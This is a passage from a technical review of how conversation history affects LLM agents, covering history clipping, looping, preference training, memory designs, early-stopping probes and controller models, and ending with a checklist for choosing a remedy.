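Clipping scored highest for all three models, but its lead over the sliding window was only 0.6 points for Llama. Summaries added little for Qwen3-8B, which suggests its gain came from deleting old rounds. Wan and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on these tasks, so the gains may be smaller on other tasks. Qwen3-8B's score barely changed when they clipped at 10 or 14 rounds instead of 12, but it fell to 62.1 when each clip kept six rounds instead of one.

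Some tasks need a longer history, which the averages do not show. Clipping the history lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 62.0 to 54.5 on ALFWorld, the household task, but raised it from 52.0 to 81.8 on the crafting task. All three models are small or old, so the results do not show how much clipping would help a current frontier agent.

A maze experiment shows why clipping can work better than a sliding window of the same average length. Agents started from the same square with one of two invented four-step histories, either coming straight to that square or going right, left, right and left. After the back-and-forth history, agents with a sliding window reached the goal in 3.1% of 64 runs, compared with 32.8% for agents with clipping. The invented steps soon dropped out of the sliding window, but the agents' own steps probably repeated the pattern and kept it there, whereas clipping left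 only one round to imitate.

Clipping also takes less compute than a sliding window. It leaves the start of the history unchanged between deletions, so the server can reuse its earlier computation. A sliding window changes the start at every round, which prevents this reuse. Wan and colleagues measured prompt processing two to seven times as fast with clipping.

For web research, a moderate amount of history worked better. On 128 difficult questions, each attempted twice, agents scored 29.3% when each clip kept six rounds and 25.0% when it kept none. When agents had only summaries of the deleted rounds, they answered before the step limit in 63.7% of runs, compared with 29.3% for clipping without summaries. Only 37.4% of those early answers were correct, compared with 56.0% without summaries. Some summaries presented guesses as facts. One named a television series as the match even though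 it also recorded that nothing confirmed one of the criteria.

#### When deleting history causes repetition

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *DeLoop* that shortening the context had the opposite effect, also with Qwen3-8B. Their main benchmark, CodeGym, requires many tool calls, and an agent often has to track which items it has already handled. They define a loop as a repeated call with the same inputs and the same result.

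With the full history, 29.0% of runs contained a loop and 31.7% succeeded. When the software summarised older steps, 57.3% of runs contained a loop and 25.1% succeeded. When it cut off the older steps, 65.3% contained a loop and 18.0% succeeded.

To isolate the cause, Chen and colleagues either kept or removed the latest completed call and its result in 300 shortened histories. The model immediately repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the record was kept and 48.8% when it was removed. A record of an action can therefore prevent repetition as well as encourage it.

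However, keeping the record of past actions does not always prevent repetition. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context. The agent still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs when summaries included an explicit list or trace of past actions. Using software to block exact duplicates left the success rate almost unchanged, at 25.3%, because the model kept proposing them.

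### Changing the training

Training can make a model less likely to imitate its history without removing that history from the context. Wan and colleagues generated training examples without rewards or expert demonstrations.

1. At each step, the model proposes one action from the full history and another from the latest six rounds.
2. The software carries out the action from the full history, so the run continues along the path that inertia favours.
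3. After at least 20 steps, the researchers save each pair in which the two actions differ.
4. They train the model to prefer the action from the short history.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(*a*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*a*⁺|*x*)) − log(π(*a*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*a*⁻|*x*))]).

Here *x* is the context, *a*⁺ the preferred action and *a*⁻ the rejected one. The model's probabilities are π₀ before training and π during it, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls when training raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the rejected one. The context *x* is always the short history, even for the action that the model proposed from the long one.

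This training raised Qwen3-8B's average from 68.9 to 72.5 with clipping and from 54.4 to 59.0 with the full history. The trained model with the full history still scored well below the untrained model with clipping. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 0.6 points with clipping and lost 0.4 with the full history. The training pairs came from the same eight kinds of task as the test, so the gains may not extend to other kinds.

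The method assumes that the action from the short history is usually better. If the agent needed a fact from an early round, training would reward it for ignoring that fact. A developer could reduce this risk by leaving out pairs from tasks where the full history gives better results.

Chen and colleagues used the same training formula with more specific pairs of preferred and rejected actions. In one run, an agent had to count clusters of online servers. It searched for an unvisited server, got the same one three times, and only then marked it as visited. The resulting pair had marking the server as the preferred action and repeating the search as the rejected one.

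Training on 8,000 such pairs cut the share of Qwen3-8B runs with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. It rose more for larger models, from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. Removing loops therefore saves steps more reliably than it raises the success rate.

Some repetition is useful, such as checking whether a long job has finished, so a repeated call counts as a loop only if it returns nothing new. After training, 69.8% of the remaining repeated calls returned new information, up from 29.9%. A version trained on several kinds of task also looped less in two other environments, AppWorld and ScienceWorld, but its success there fell by 1.2 and 2.0 points. Training on planted errors is also limited, since its gains carried over poorly to models' own mistakes.

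### Changing the stored memory

Clearing the context does not help if a stored note brings the same mistake back. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle that could restore an error even after someone deletes the note. Suppose an agent concludes from a few projects that Alder is always a better charting library than Birch, saves this as a rule, and therefore uses Alder in later projects. When the agent next looks for lessons in its records, it finds many successful projects with Alder and none with Birch, so it writes the rule again.

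Wang and colleagues tested a memory that keeps records of past runs and their outcomes but no general rules. For each new task, the agent either reads relevant records directly or uses them to write temporary guidance, which the software then deletes. The guidance can describe patterns from successful runs, lay out a plan, or warn against mistakes from failed runs. A selector chooses among these options based on how well each has worked on similar tasks and how many extra model calls it needs.

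The experiments covered three models and three benchmarks, with ten rounds of practice. The average success rate on new tasks was 59.9% with temporary guidance, 53.5% with stored records alone, 49.0% with stored rules alone, and 49.3% with both records and rules stored. These memory designs differ in several ways, but a more direct comparison changed only whether the agent kept or discarded the guidance it had written.

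| Model and benchmark | Guidance kept | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Evidence that errors reproduce themselves is weaker. The researchers flagged a rule if agents did worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most settings, rules written from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged too. Hard tasks could produce both results without any error passing from one rule to the next. Discarding guidance does not fully break the cycle, because the guidance still shapes the runs that the agent records.

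It also discards reliable knowledge. In a separate test on 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% without stored skills, 40% with useful ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. A good rule can therefore be worth keeping, but screening rules first did not reliably identify which to keep. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules, success with a rule-based memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the screened rules to the temporary-guidance system lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

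### Changing the decision to stop

The software can end a run that is going badly and start a new one with an empty context. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, tried to detect such runs early. They trained probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state, to predict, after each of the first six rounds, whether the run would eventually fail. The software ends a run if the predicted risk exceeds that round's threshold.

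A developer first chooses what share of the runs that would eventually succeed must pass all six checks. Two checks that each keep 98% of these runs may together keep only 96%, so Ruan and colleagues set the thresholds jointly. At a target of 90%, the probes saved up to 60.2% of generated tokens on a crafting task and 54.9% on a shopping task. At a target of 95%, they saved up to 45.0% and 41.5%. The models had only 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

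To guarantee that a target share of successful runs will survive the checks, the developer needs a separate sample of successful runs. Even if all *n* runs in the sample survive, the highest survival rate the developer can guarantee with 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/*n*). A target of 95% therefore requires at least 59 successful runs, and 99% requires 299. If the checks end any of those runs, the developer needs a larger sample.

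Ruan and colleagues did not test whether new attempts would succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of runs, and the probes keep 90% of those successes while saving 60% of the tokens. Two monitored attempts would use fewer tokens than one full run and, if the attempts are independent, at least one would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 0.36)² = 0.59. But if the agent always succeeds on 40% of tasks and always fails on the rest, new attempts could not raise its success rate above 40%.

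The second case may be common. For one model on the crafting task, the probe could tell failures from successes fairly well after the first action, when the agent had almost no history. Many of those failures probably came from hard tasks or initial misunderstandings, which a fresh start may not fix. Ending a run also discards what the agent has learned, so the software should save verified facts for the next attempt.

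Another approach is to let a second model decide when the agent should change course. Vats (2026), in *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 21 tasks in a computer terminal. The software consulted the second model, called the controller, after repeated failures, after repeated commands or output, every ten steps, and whenever the agent asked to finish. The controller could let the agent continue or finish, abandon the run, or advise the agent to investigate, recover or verify its work. Each arm of the experiment had 63 attempts.

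| Controller | Tasks passed | Cost compared with no controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | +24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | +47% |
| Jev 1.13, a small decision model | 73.0% | +19% |
| Random choices | 71.4% | −2% |

The random arm chose each option about as often as Jev had in earlier runs. Its lower cost suggests that Jev's choices, rather than the interruptions, made the agent more expensive. When the agent worked without a controller, 87% of its requests to finish came from runs that passed. Jev would have asked for more checks after 29 of 53 such requests, although 23 of those 29 runs passed.

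No controller abandoned a run, even though 10 of the 17 failures without a controller ended at a time or cost limit. Abandoning runs, the option most likely to save money, therefore had no effect. With so few tasks, the difference in pass rate between Jev and no controller could lie anywhere from −11 to +13 points, so the experiment gives much stronger evidence that cost increased than that success was equal. In the earlier experiment with failed search tools, removing every action except answering worked better than giving the agent more information.

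### Choosing a remedy

1. **Check that history causes the loss.** Branch from a state saved before the agent goes wrong, with the original history in one branch and a neutral one in the other. If the results match, changing the history will not help.

2. **Find which part of the history matters.** Replace the agent's answers, its reasoning, its failed calls and its stored rules separately. Include successful runs, because failed runs alone cannot reveal which parts the agent needs.

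3. **Try the cheapest change that targets that part.** The table suggests where to start.

| Source of the loss | First change to try | Tasks to check for harm |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier answer | Hide the answer but keep the evidence | Follow-up requests that refer to the answer |
| A repeated pattern of actions | Clip older rounds | Tasks that require a record of completed items |
| Past errors that exist only in the text | Use built-in reasoning or a shorter context | Tasks that depend on an early instruction |
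| An error still present in a file or database | Add a note that identifies and corrects it | Tasks where the earlier work was correct |
| A search shaped by an early guess | Tell the agent to seek opposing evidence | Questions where the guess is right |
| A faulty stored rule | Return to the original records | Tasks where a reliable rule saves work |
| Continuing after useless results | Set a limit that the software enforces | Tasks where the tool starts working again |

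4. **Measure again on new tasks of both kinds.** Test tasks that the history harmed and tasks that need it, and report the results separately. Count rescued failures and spoiled successes as well as the average score and the cost. If the likely range still includes a large loss, run more tasks before calling the change safe.

5. **Weight the results by how often each kind of task occurs.** If a change adds 10 points on 30% of an agent's tasks and costs 6 points on the other 70%, the overall effect is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 6 = −1.2 points. The developer should then apply it only to the first kind, provided the software can tell them apart. If it cannot, training is the next option to test, on the same two sets of tasks.
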